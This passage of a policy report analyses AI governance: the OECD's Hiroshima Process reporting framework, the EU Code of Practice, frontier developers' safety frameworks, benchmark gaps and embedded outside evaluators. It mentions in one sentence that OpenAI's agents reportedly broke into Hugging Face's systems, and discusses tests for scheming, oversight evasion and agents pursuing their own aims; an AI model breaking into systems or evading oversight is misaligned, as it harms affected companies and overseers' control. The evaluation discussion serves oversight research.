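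After the pilot, the OECD planned to compare the draft with other reporting schemes, remove duplication, shorten the text and build an online form. These plans suggest that participants found the draft long and too similar to paperwork they already did. The OECD also planned a "brand" to identify participating organisations.

### How the Reporting Framework works

The OECD opened the Reporting Framework on 7 February 2025. The first version has 39 questions in seven sections, which cover:

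- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and securing information
- publishing reports on advanced AI systems
- governance and incidents
- labelling AI-generated content
- safety research
- wider benefits to society

Each section of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* lists the related actions in the G7 code. Companies answer nearly all the questions in free text of any length. Some are quite specific, such as how often a company reviews its security measures and whether it has a programme to detect insider threats. Others are very open, such as what steps it takes "to address risks and vulnerabilities across the AI lifecycle".

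An organisation can file a report if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. This may exclude Chinese developers, since China is not an OECD member, and none of them has filed a report.

The OECD's rules for the first version require an organisation to answer every question, confirm that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and file again at least every 12 months. The OECD publishes each report in full. Its staff check that the organisation comes from an eligible country, that no answer is missing and that the links work, but they do not assess the substance of the answers. A company can therefore answer a question about dangerous capabilities with a link to its own website, provided the link works.

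An organisation that commits to the code and completes the questionnaire can appear with its name and logo on the OECD's website under the Hiroshima brand. The OECD states that this listing is not an endorsement of the organisation's practices or a certification that it complies with the code.

The OECD may remove an organisation from the brand page if it misses the yearly deadline, ignores a request for more information, gives inaccurate answers or does not act as its report describes. This gives the voluntary code a weak sanction. The OECD does not verify the answers, so a journalist, whistleblower or regulator would normally have to discover a mismatch first. Removal is also a small penalty for a company with hundreds of millions of users, because few of them have seen the page.

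### Who filed in the first round

Different sources give different totals for the first round because reports kept arriving for most of 2025. The OECD's register shows 19 reports by 23 April 2025, 20 by the end of May, 24 by late November and 25 by 29 December. The total was still 25 in May 2026.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI filed reports in April 2025, and Amazon followed in October. Meta, xAI and Mistral AI did not file. Meta has not signed the EU's Code of Practice either. Mistral's absence is harder to explain, because it signed the EU's Code, which requires far more than the G7's reporting system.

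The fullest outside review of the first round of Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reports is *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), which covers the 24 reports available in late November 2025. Nine came from Japanese organisations and seven from American ones. Eighteen of the organisations had at least 250 employees, and three had fewer than ten. No organisation from France, Italy or the United Kingdom filed in the first round, although all three countries belong to the G7 and Italy held the presidency while the OECD was designing the questionnaire.

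Seventeen organisations had joined the task force that helped to develop the reporting system, but Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of them filed reports. In their survey of people who work on AI, about half of the 110 respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail.

### What the OECD found in the reports

The OECD's analysis of the first 20 reports, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, appeared in September 2025. Larger technology companies tended to consider risks to society as a whole and had more advanced ways of evaluating them, according to a summary in the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, much like the risk tiers in the EU's Code.

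Practice was weaker in other areas. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but technical tools such as watermarks were mainly at the trial stage in larger companies. Companies that sell to consumers often published information about their models, while those that sell to other businesses mostly disclosed it through contracts. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an earlier review of 19 reports, also found that openness about training data varied considerably.

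All of this comes from companies' own reports. In its announcement of the analysis, the OECD (2025) said that many organisations were developing "increasingly sophisticated methods" to evaluate and reduce risks. That may well be true, but the answers were unverified and there was no earlier round to compare them with, so they are poor evidence of a trend.

Some participants found preparing a report useful internally because it made their legal, technical and executive teams agree on who was responsible for what. This benefit is plausible, particularly for a company whose policies are scattered across departments, and it doesn't depend on anyone outside reading the report.

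### Why the answers are hard to compare

The G7 wanted reports that readers could compare. The OECD acknowledges that comparability was sometimes limited, partly because its broad definition of advanced AI allowed very different organisations to take part. A developer of frontier models and a small team working on a regional language model answered the same questions.

Companies also did not know what to report on. Bogen and colleagues found that 13 of the 24 reports described company-wide practices, ten also gave details of particular models, and one focused on specific models. Eight organisations wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers, meaning users of other companies' AI, while the rest took a mixed or different approach. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

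A customer choosing between two suppliers could therefore find one company's general policy on red-teaming and the other's account of tests on a single product, and still not know which product was safer. Organisations described their tests but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results. Most also did not clearly distinguish the measures they had in place from those they were only planning or trying out.

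The wording of the questions was partly to blame. Many took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company could answer by confirming that it had a policy. Bogen and colleagues noticed this especially with privacy, where companies said they had safeguards but gave little detail about them.

One possible remedy is to score the reports. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the first 19 organisations and presented a draft scoring system at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025. According to the OECD's post about the interviews, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, several participants objected strongly. They feared rankings would discourage companies from taking part and reward those best at presenting themselves.

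The objection has some merit. A company that admitted its filters had failed in a third of tests might score worse than one that wrote vaguely about "robust safeguards". But companies also have an obvious interest in avoiding a ranking, and without any comparison a careful developer gets little credit. Scoring answers on how specific they are, regardless of the results they disclose, would avoid penalising honesty. Bogen and colleagues propose related measures: setting minimum expectations for some answers, publishing examples of good ones, and having companies state which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked.

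### Two answers about external testing

The April 2025 reports by OpenAI and Anthropic show how much the answers can differ. Question 1f covers whether and how a company uses independent outside experts to identify and assess risks.

In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI answers "Yes" and refers back to an earlier question about testing. There it writes that more than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries, examined its GPT-4o model before release. They had access to versions of the model at different stages over several months. OpenAI also says that the American and British AI safety institutes, METR and Apollo Research have tested its models. It cites published findings on its o1 model, including Apollo's tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims.

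Readers can check some of this against OpenAI's published document on o1, which should contain the results from Apollo and METR. Either organisation could also object if OpenAI had misdescribed its work. The answer omits details that matter for judging the tests, such as how long METR and Apollo had, whether they saw a version without safeguards, and whether anything they found delayed a release. It also gives examples of models that outsiders tested but does not state whether outsiders test every major model. GPT-4.5 appears elsewhere in the report, but the answer names no outside tester for it.

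Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same question by referring readers to two sections of the Transparency Hub on the company's website. The answer names no tester, model or result. Most of Anthropic's other answers take the same form. The whole report is ten pages long, compared with 30 for OpenAI's and 60 for Microsoft's, according to Bogen and colleagues' table of the reports.

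A company that gives a short answer may test just as much as one that gives a long answer. The linked pages may contain more than OpenAI's answer does, and keeping the information in one place saves a company from rewriting it for every scheme. But a company can change its website at any time. Someone checking in 2027 what Anthropic disclosed about external testing in April 2025 will find the link on the OECD's site, but the text on the linked page may be different. This defeats one purpose of yearly reports, which is to show how practices change.

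Bogen and colleagues observed that some of the companies under the closest public scrutiny gave less detailed answers and directed readers to documents they controlled, although they could easily have answered in detail. Smaller organisations, which had fewer documents to link to, tended to write their answers out.

A determined reader can learn from these reports which topics a company has considered and where to look for more information, but not whether its testing is good enough. That judgment requires the test results and a justification for the release, which the AI Office receives under the EU's Code.

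### Version 2.0 and the second round

The OECD launched a new version of the questionnaire in Paris on 28 May 2026, during the French presidency of the G7. The new version is simpler and more structured, and the OECD first tested it with organisations from seven countries (OECD, 2026). It has different questions for model developers, application developers and deployers, so a company that only uses a chatbot no longer has to explain how it filters training data. It also covers newer technology such as AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

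The sections are the same as before, but some of the questions have changed, and organisations now answer partly by choosing from set options. *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications for organisations that want to take part, explains these changes. Set options should make answers easier to compare and quicker to write. They could also make answers less informative, since an organisation could select "we use external testers" without saying who the testers are.

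The OECD has also aligned the questionnaire with other risk management schemes, including its own guidance on due diligence for responsible AI, so a company can reuse material it has prepared for another purpose. But the OECD states in its disclaimer that taking part "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks", so a developer cannot offer its G7 report as proof that it meets the AI Act.

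The main aim of version 2.0 was to attract more organisations, especially small and medium-sized ones. The OECD says it extends reporting from large model developers to the wider range of companies that build and use AI. By the launch, more than 50 organisations had pledged to file reports, and the Japanese ministry puts the number at 57.

By 30 November 2026, the register listed 35 second-round reports, 31 of them published on 2 October. Ten came from France, which had none in the first round, so the French presidency of the G7 seems to have encouraged reporting there. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI filed again, and the Canadian developer Cohere filed for the first time. One American entry is unnamed and is probably Google's.

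At that point, only about 20 of the organisations on the OECD's list of pledges had a second-round report on the register. Mistral AI and Amazon were among those that had pledged but not yet filed. Meta and xAI had neither pledged nor filed.

Amazon was also one of nine first-round organisations that had gone more than a year without submitting a new report. Under the original rules, the OECD could remove them from the brand page for this. When it announced version 2.0, the OECD only "invited" organisations to update their reports annually, which suggests it would rather keep participants than enforce the deadline.

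The OECD still does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" reports before publishing them, according to its current disclaimer. The next analysis, listed as forthcoming on the OECD's page about the framework, is to include reports that arrived by 1 September 2026. The 2025 analysis covered 20 reports. The same page gives the number as 25, which includes five that arrived after the analysis was published.

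By its second round, the reporting system had moved far from the code it was meant to monitor. The G7 code addresses developers of the most advanced AI, but the new filers include RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris. Reports from such organisations may help other companies that are starting to use AI, but they reveal little about whether frontier developers test for dangerous capabilities. A report from Meta or xAI would be more useful for that purpose than dozens from small firms.

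### What each system requires after an incident

Incident reporting is one of the few subjects that the G7 code, the OECD's questionnaire and the EU's rules all cover. The OECD based several questions in the first version of its questionnaire on the code's incident provisions (actions 2 and 4). Among other things, it asked whether a company uses incident reports to identify risks, lets outsiders report problems, records how it dealt with them, and shares information about incidents "as appropriate".

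These questions are about a company's general practices, so a company can answer them without mentioning a single incident. It could even answer "no" to every question about incidents and still complete the questionnaire. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it shares information about incidents "when appropriate", through contact with customers and partners, legal disclosures where required, and public posts about incidents with a broader impact. Anthropic again referred readers to its website, but added that it had signed an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities with other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

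The table compares the G7 code and the questionnaire with the EU's duty to report serious incidents.

| | G7 code | OECD questionnaire (first version) | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it compulsory? | No | No | Yes, under Article 55 of the AI Act |
| What counts as an incident? | No definition | No definition | A list of serious harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches |
| What does the company provide? | Information it considers appropriate | A description of its practices | A report on each serious incident |
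| Who receives it? | Other companies, governments, researchers or the public | The public | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| When? | No deadline | Once a year | Within 2 to 15 days for signatories of the Code of Practice, and "without undue delay" for others |
| What if the company does nothing? | No penalty | Possible removal from the brand page | Possible fine |

Suppose a developer that has signed the EU's Code and also files G7 reports discovers on 1 March that someone has stolen the weights of its best model. It must report the theft to the AI Office by 6 March. Under the G7 code it should also share information about the theft, but it can decide what to share, with whom and when. If its next report to the OECD is due in October, it can describe in detail how it handles incidents and leave the theft out. The OECD would have no reason to object unless the omission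 made an answer inaccurate.

The EU's AI Office need not publish what it receives, and the G7's public reports need not contain any incidents, so outsiders may learn very little from either system. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Google had by then filed a G7 report and signed the EU's Code. It may still have had an internal procedure, since neither step required it to publish one.

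### Whether any government has made the code binding

No G7 member appears to have given the code legal force. Japan, which started the Hiroshima Process, has done the most to promote it, and this may be one reason Japanese organisations filed more first-round reports than those of any other country. Its ministry's guide of June 2026 explains how to answer each section and gives good examples from the first round, but still describes the code as voluntary.

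Canada, which held the G7 presidency in 2025, produced a toolkit to help smaller companies apply the code when they adopt AI. In December 2025, the G7 ministers praised the reporting system for providing transparency "through voluntary actions by AI providers" and asked the OECD to make the reports easier to understand. Neither step created a duty, and the EU's binding rules come from the AI Act, not the G7 code.

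The G7 has concentrated instead on recruiting more governments. In May 2024, Japan launched a Friends Group for countries that support the process, with 49 countries and regions according to Habuka and Socol de la Osa. The group had grown to 66 by March 2026, when it announced an action plan for the year at a meeting in Tokyo. Joining does not require a country to adopt any regulation.

A G7 report could still have legal consequences indirectly. A company confirms that its answers are accurate, and in many countries the law already forbids businesses to mislead customers or investors. If a developer falsely reported that outside experts had tested every model, someone might be able to sue. The vague wording of many answers makes such a case difficult, because it is hard to prove that a company did not share information "when appropriate".

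Governments could also reward reporting. Bogen and colleagues suggest that members of the Friends Group count a meaningful report in a company's favour when they award contracts or funding. Developers that want government business would then have a commercial reason to file, without any new AI law. To decide which reports were meaningful, however, officials would have to judge the substance of the answers, which the OECD has so far declined to do.

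## August 2025 to 2026: what developers' frameworks and tests show

The EU's duties for the most capable models began to apply in August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine anyone for breaching them. Signatories of the Code of Practice send Frameworks and Model Reports to the AI Office. These documents would be the best evidence of what companies did in that year, but they are mostly confidential. Outsiders have to judge from the safety frameworks that companies publish, the tests they disclose and the terms on which they give outside evaluators access.

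Developers began publishing safety frameworks before the Code existed. Anthropic released the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. At an international summit in Seoul in 2024, other companies promised to write their own.

### How the published frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded the twelve frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, based their 65 weighted criteria on risk management practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. The researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion and gave a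 firm promise more credit than a phrase such as "may consider".

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best provision for each criterion from any of the twelve frameworks would have scored 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore seems to come from companies not adopting what a competitor has already put in writing.

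The commonest gaps were these:

- **Unknown risks.** Nine companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk they had not already listed, and the other three scored no more than 10%.
- **Acceptable risk.** All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. None gave both a severity and a probability.
- **Loss of control.** The median score for safeguards against models escaping human control was 6%. Companies mostly described research they hoped to do.
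- **Outside evaluators.** No company promised to let them publish their findings without interference.

The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, and Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational. They also graded only the commitments companies made in their documents, so a company with good safety practices would score badly if it wrote little about them, and a company could score well even if it broke its commitments. For example, xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card.

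The scores also do not measure compliance with the Code. The criteria resemble some of the Code's provisions, but the document a company publishes may differ from the one it sends to the AI Office. Anthropic, for instance, published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025, and the study graded the older policy because that one was more comprehensive.

In July 2026, independent experts made a comparable assessment for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). They gave nine companies letter grades, using SaferAI's headings for the part on safety frameworks. Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The other four, including Mistral AI, which has signed the Code, had published no framework. The Code requires publication only where necessary, so the public cannot tell whether Mistral has sent a Framework to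 the AI Office.

One assessment used letter grades and the other used percentages, so comparing them cannot show whether the average framework improved. Many of the criticisms appeared in both, though. In 2026 the reviewers still found that companies rarely expressed risk thresholds in numbers and that independent oversight was weak. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous.

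### What companies changed when they revised their frameworks

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) tracked 710 commitments through twelve framework revisions by seven companies. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. For example, Google DeepMind had set one threshold at a model "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" AI research compared with 2020–2024 rates. The next version dropped the dates and the "2x".

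The 75% figure leaves out new commitments. In the six revisions that companies made before 2026, Zhu counts 113 commitments that were weakened, removed or relocated, and 84 that were new or stronger. In the six from 2026, the figures are 117 and 166. Most of that shift is due to Meta, whose 2026 revision contains 57 new commitments. Without Meta, the 2026 figures are 106 and 96. These counts give a minor reporting promise the same weight as a promise to stop training.

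When companies published accounts of their revisions, they left out 30% of the material changes. For another 34%, they named only the general kind of commitment involved or did not say whether it had been strengthened or weakened. They were more likely to leave out a weakening than a strengthening.

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its framework, dropping its promise to pause unilaterally and explaining why at length. Stelling and colleagues cite this as an example of more transparent change. However, Zhu found 86 material changes in the revision, 27 of which Anthropic did not identify in its explanation, even in general terms. One of these was the removal of a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

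These counts are somewhat uncertain because Claude models did much of the coding and no human apart from Zhu checked it independently. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies studied. Repeat runs, also by Claude models, changed the totals by a few percentage points but not the main findings.

Zhu argues that a vague summary can satisfy the Code's requirement for a changelog, and proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction. The public needs such a list more than the AI Office, which receives each version and can compare them itself.

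### What the standard benchmarks leave out

A framework's usefulness depends on the tests that show when a model has crossed one of its thresholds. AI developers often report results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. In August 2025, *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined how well six well-known benchmarks cover what companies should assess under the Code.

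The researchers took 13 capabilities from the Code, such as offensive hacking, and nine "propensities", or behavioural tendencies, such as discriminatory bias. Human experts labelled 597 sample questions by which of these they tested. The researchers then tried three language models on the same sample and had the one that agreed best with the experts, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, label all 194,955 questions. A question could count towards several categories.

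More than half the questions tested whether a model makes things up, and more than a quarter tested for bias. Coverage of the more dangerous capabilities was tiny:

| What the questions test | Questions out of 194,955 |
|---|---|
| Making things up (hallucination) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving people | 642 |
| Offensive hacking | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 17 |
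| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |

Prandi and colleagues also grouped the categories under the Code's four specified risks, and found 88.2% coverage for harmful manipulation, 1.7% for weapons, 0.8% for cyber offence and 0.4% for loss of control. The figure for manipulation is misleading because it consists almost entirely of questions on hallucination and bias. A model's factual errors reveal little about whether it could persuade someone to make a bad decision. Only about 0.3% of the questions concern the ability to manipulate or deceive.

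The choice of benchmarks makes the gap look larger than it was. The study omitted confidential outside tests and SecureBio's tests, even though it lists SecureBio's among those OpenAI and Anthropic use. It therefore shows that a company could not satisfy the Code with the best-known public benchmarks alone, not that nobody tested for these dangers. A developer that ran all six benchmarks on a model like Brightwater's Tern would have nearly 195,000 answers, only 31 of them about hacking.

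Since then, specialised tests have covered much of what these benchmarks miss, at least at the leading companies. OpenAI arranged outside assessments of GPT-5, released the same month as the study, that covered long-running autonomy, scheming, subversion of oversight, laboratory planning and hacking. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, including pre-release versions, for deception and sabotage.

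Automating AI research, which none of the benchmark questions tested, now gets outside scrutiny too. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger of its models automating research and development, and expected Anthropic to amend the public version afterwards. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR used this access to assess the risk of AI agents inside the companies pursuing aims of their own.

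Coverage is still uneven. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI had no data on the automation of AI research, and Meta had left out manipulation. None of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people do harm, the kind of test the fictional Brightwater based its risk tiers on. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use.

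Results from bespoke tests are harder to compare across companies than benchmark results because each company uses different tasks and tools. A common public set of tests for the Code's risks has been slower to arrive. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme that also judges what AI agents do over many steps and links the results to EU rules. But the scheme has yet to be validated in practice, and it relies on three of the same six benchmarks to test factual accuracy, knowledge and general reasoning.

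### OpenAI and Meta compared

OpenAI has signed the Code and Meta has refused, so comparing their frameworks gives a rough check on whether companies that sign make stricter public commitments. Stelling and colleagues graded the second version of OpenAI's framework, which was still the latest in Zhu's collection in September 2026. Meta has since replaced the version of its framework that they graded.

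OpenAI scored 28% and Meta 27% on analysing and evaluating risk, which includes setting risk thresholds. OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into "High" and "Critical" levels and defines a few of these levels with numbers. For example, a model reaches one threshold for self-improvement if it can achieve a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keep that up for several months. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not state what probability of such harm it would accept.

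Meta started with the disasters it wanted to prevent, then worked out what a model would need to be able to do to enable them. One was a fully automated break-in at a company whose network follows the best security practices. The threshold applied only if Meta's model would "uniquely enable" the attack, so the model would not meet it if a competitor's public model could already do the same. In the same situation, an OpenAI model would still meet OpenAI's threshold, although OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards in response to what competitors do.

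The Future of Life Institute's reviewers praised the detail that Meta's 2026 framework adds on how threats could unfold, but objected that the framework discloses no thresholds and covers a narrower range of risks than before. Meta now seems to be behind OpenAI on this point.

The difference is larger on external evaluation. OpenAI's framework requires independent security audits for models at the High level. It also provides for outsiders to test its safeguards, but only where OpenAI considers this necessary and good testers are available. In the first version, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The second version makes this optional, a change Zhu could not find in any of OpenAI's twelve changelog entries. Under its earlier framework, Meta might involve outside experts but did not commit to an audit, and in 2026 the reviewers were still urging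 it to set one up.

As a signatory, OpenAI has accepted the Code's commitment on external evaluation, even where its own framework leaves such evaluation optional. Meta has not signed the Code or made a similar commitment, but it took part in METR's pilot and gave outsiders access to its best internal models.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 two signatories went further and invited evaluators to work inside their companies. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees now had office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

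METR may publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and the company cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR may publicly object to them if it does not reveal the redacted information. This is close to the commitment that none of the twelve frameworks contained a year earlier. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic requires evaluators to own no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally.

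Anthropic gives other outside evaluators less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report and needs Anthropic's permission to publish its review. Evaluators in a middle tier see more than SecureBio does and may publish without approval.

OpenAI followed on 16 November by signing a safety agreement with four organisations, whose roles ITPro describes in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will check OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, writing mainly for OpenAI's researchers but also publishing its findings.

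Apollo's terms are the best documented. It will have six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. According to Apollo's announcement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, although it can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

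An OpenAI engineer might tell Apollo, for example, that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week. Apollo could report this if the logs showed the gap. Otherwise, it would need OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say only that the company had refused and how the refusal limited its conclusions.

Critics pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and could not read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that such arrangements have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen them. The agreement falls short of Altman's promise, but it lets outsiders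 see considerably more than they could a year earlier.

Both arrangements give evaluators broader access than the Code focuses on, but they cover less than the evaluations it calls for. The Code mainly covers access to a model, whereas METR can also see how Anthropic runs its safety work, and Apollo can examine training data and records of how OpenAI intervened in training. However, the Code calls for an external evaluation of each new model before release, on every systemic risk, unless an exception applies. Apollo's four months of work on one kind of misbehaviour would not show whether OpenAI's next model could help someone make a pathogen.

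The Code is also stricter about publication in some cases. Evaluators who receive free access to a model after its release can normally publish within 30 business days, so Anthropic could not use an agreement like SecureBio's to meet that commitment. The Code is no stricter than the companies on the choice of evaluators, since it also lets developers choose their own. It does not rule out paying evaluators as such, although the Future of Life Institute counts payments by OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the limits on their testers' independence.

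### How much the EU can take credit for

The Code asks for frameworks, outside tests and embedded evaluators much like those developers now have, but the dates suggest that the AI Act did not cause the frameworks or the tests. Twelve companies published frameworks after a voluntary promise in Seoul, and outsiders have tested OpenAI's models before release since GPT-4 in 2023. In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI also listed outside testers for o3, which it released three months before the final Code appeared.

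The embedded evaluators came later, but the companies gave other reasons for them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed the idea in a September essay, after the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI linked its agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that its signatories, which include Meta as well as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and xAI, agreed to independent evaluations.

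The strongest rival explanation for published frameworks is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework and, within 30 days of any material change, to publish the new text with a justification. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The EU's Code does not generally require publication.

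Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework fits the Californian explanation well. It appeared the month before California's SB 53 took effect, and Zhu notes that its commitment to justify changes within 30 days follows the law's wording almost exactly. A company that must satisfy both laws may also write one document for both, and outsiders then could not separate the effects of the two laws.

SB 53 might encourage weaker promises, because a company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less. There is no clear sign of this so far. In the twelve revisions Zhu traced, companies weakened, removed or relocated 78% of the commitments they changed before the law took effect and 72% of those they changed afterwards. Twelve revisions are too few to tell whether the law had an effect. Companies were also loosening their promises before either set of rules applied.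 In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time a model reached the third. Obsolete found that when Claude Opus 4 reached the third level in May 2025, the company had not defined the fourth in the detail it had originally promised.

Signatories of the Code have not consistently pulled ahead of Meta, which did not sign it. This suggests that signing did not have a large effect. Between the last two editions of the Future of Life Institute's index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI, which signed the Safety and Security chapter, fell from fourth to seventh. Mistral, another signatory, came last. The AI Act itself may still have had an effect, because Meta has the same statutory duties as the signatories and may have improved its framework partly to meet them.

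There is somewhat better evidence that the EU has influenced which risks companies consider. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers added sections on harmful manipulation, misalignment and autonomous replication to their frameworks in 2025, the year the Code required signatories to cover manipulation and loss of control. Google DeepMind, whose parent company signed the Code, was among those that added manipulation. But coverage is still uneven. Stelling and colleagues found that only Google DeepMind's framework, of the twelve they studied, covered all four of hacking, weapons, manipulation and automated AI research, although at least six other companies in the study had signed the Code's safety chapter.

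The EU can most safely take credit for the confidential documents companies send the AI Office, since without the Code they would have no reason to submit a Framework and Model Reports in the form it prescribes. The Office is better placed than any outside researcher to find out whether writing these documents has led any company to delay a release or add a safeguard. It could compare a company's first Model Report with its latest, and ask what the company changed between the first draft and the release.

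## 2023 to 2026: technical standards arrive late

Developers' safety frameworks are hard to compare partly because each company chooses its own tests and limits. Harmonised standards could give companies a common method. The AI Act allows for such standards for high-risk AI systems and GPAI models, and a company that follows one gains the presumption of conformity. But the standards for high-risk systems are well behind schedule, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for GPAI models.

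### How a standard gains legal effect

Only EN 18286, the standard on quality management, has completed the whole procedure. It took six steps:

1. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two of the three recognised European standards bodies, for standards on high-risk AI. The request listed the subjects to cover and set a deadline.
2. Experts in the two bodies' joint committee on AI, JTC 21, wrote a draft. National standards bodies appoint these experts.
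3. CEN and CENELEC submitted the draft for public comment in October 2025. People comment through their national standards body. In Germany, DIN (2026) accepted comments until 20 April 2026.
4. The national bodies approve the final text, normally in a separate vote. CEN-CENELEC announced the publication of EN 18286 on 30 July 2026.
5. The Commission checked the finished standard against the Act and against its own request.
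6. The Commission cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity began on 14 October 2026.

In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said that seven of its officials had joined JTC 21 as observers. It said they have no vote and do not write the standards, but they explain the law to the experts and point out problems that could later lead the Commission to reject a draft.

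The Commission makes the final check using a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and it should avoid interpreting the law. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that falls short, but it cannot rewrite the technical content.

The European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a cited standard, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. If it withdraws the citation, the presumption ends.

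### Two missed deadlines

The 2023 request gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025 to deliver the standards. Two months before the deadline, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the level of technical detail, the structure and scope, and how the standards fitted together.

CEN and CENELEC missed the April deadline. In June 2025 the Commission updated its request and extended the deadline to August, which they also missed, as the European Parliament records. The extension left little time to finish drafts that had needed so much work in February.

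JTC 21 also had to start work from a proposal that legislators were still changing, because the European Commission made its first request for standards seven months before negotiators agreed on the AI Act. The Commission replaced that request in 2025 with one based on the final law. Starting early probably still saved time overall, even though some of the work had to keep up with changes to the text.

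In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the standards. According to the Longterm Wiki, standards due in late 2026 could skip the separate final vote if the national bodies had already approved them at the comment stage. This saves time, but the national bodies then do not vote on changes that the experts make in response to comments.

The Commission could have written the missing rules itself as "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so but might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It preferred to support JTC 21 because standards reflect a consensus between industry and other groups. As a result, companies would still have no complete set of standards when their duties began.

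### The legislators postpone the duties

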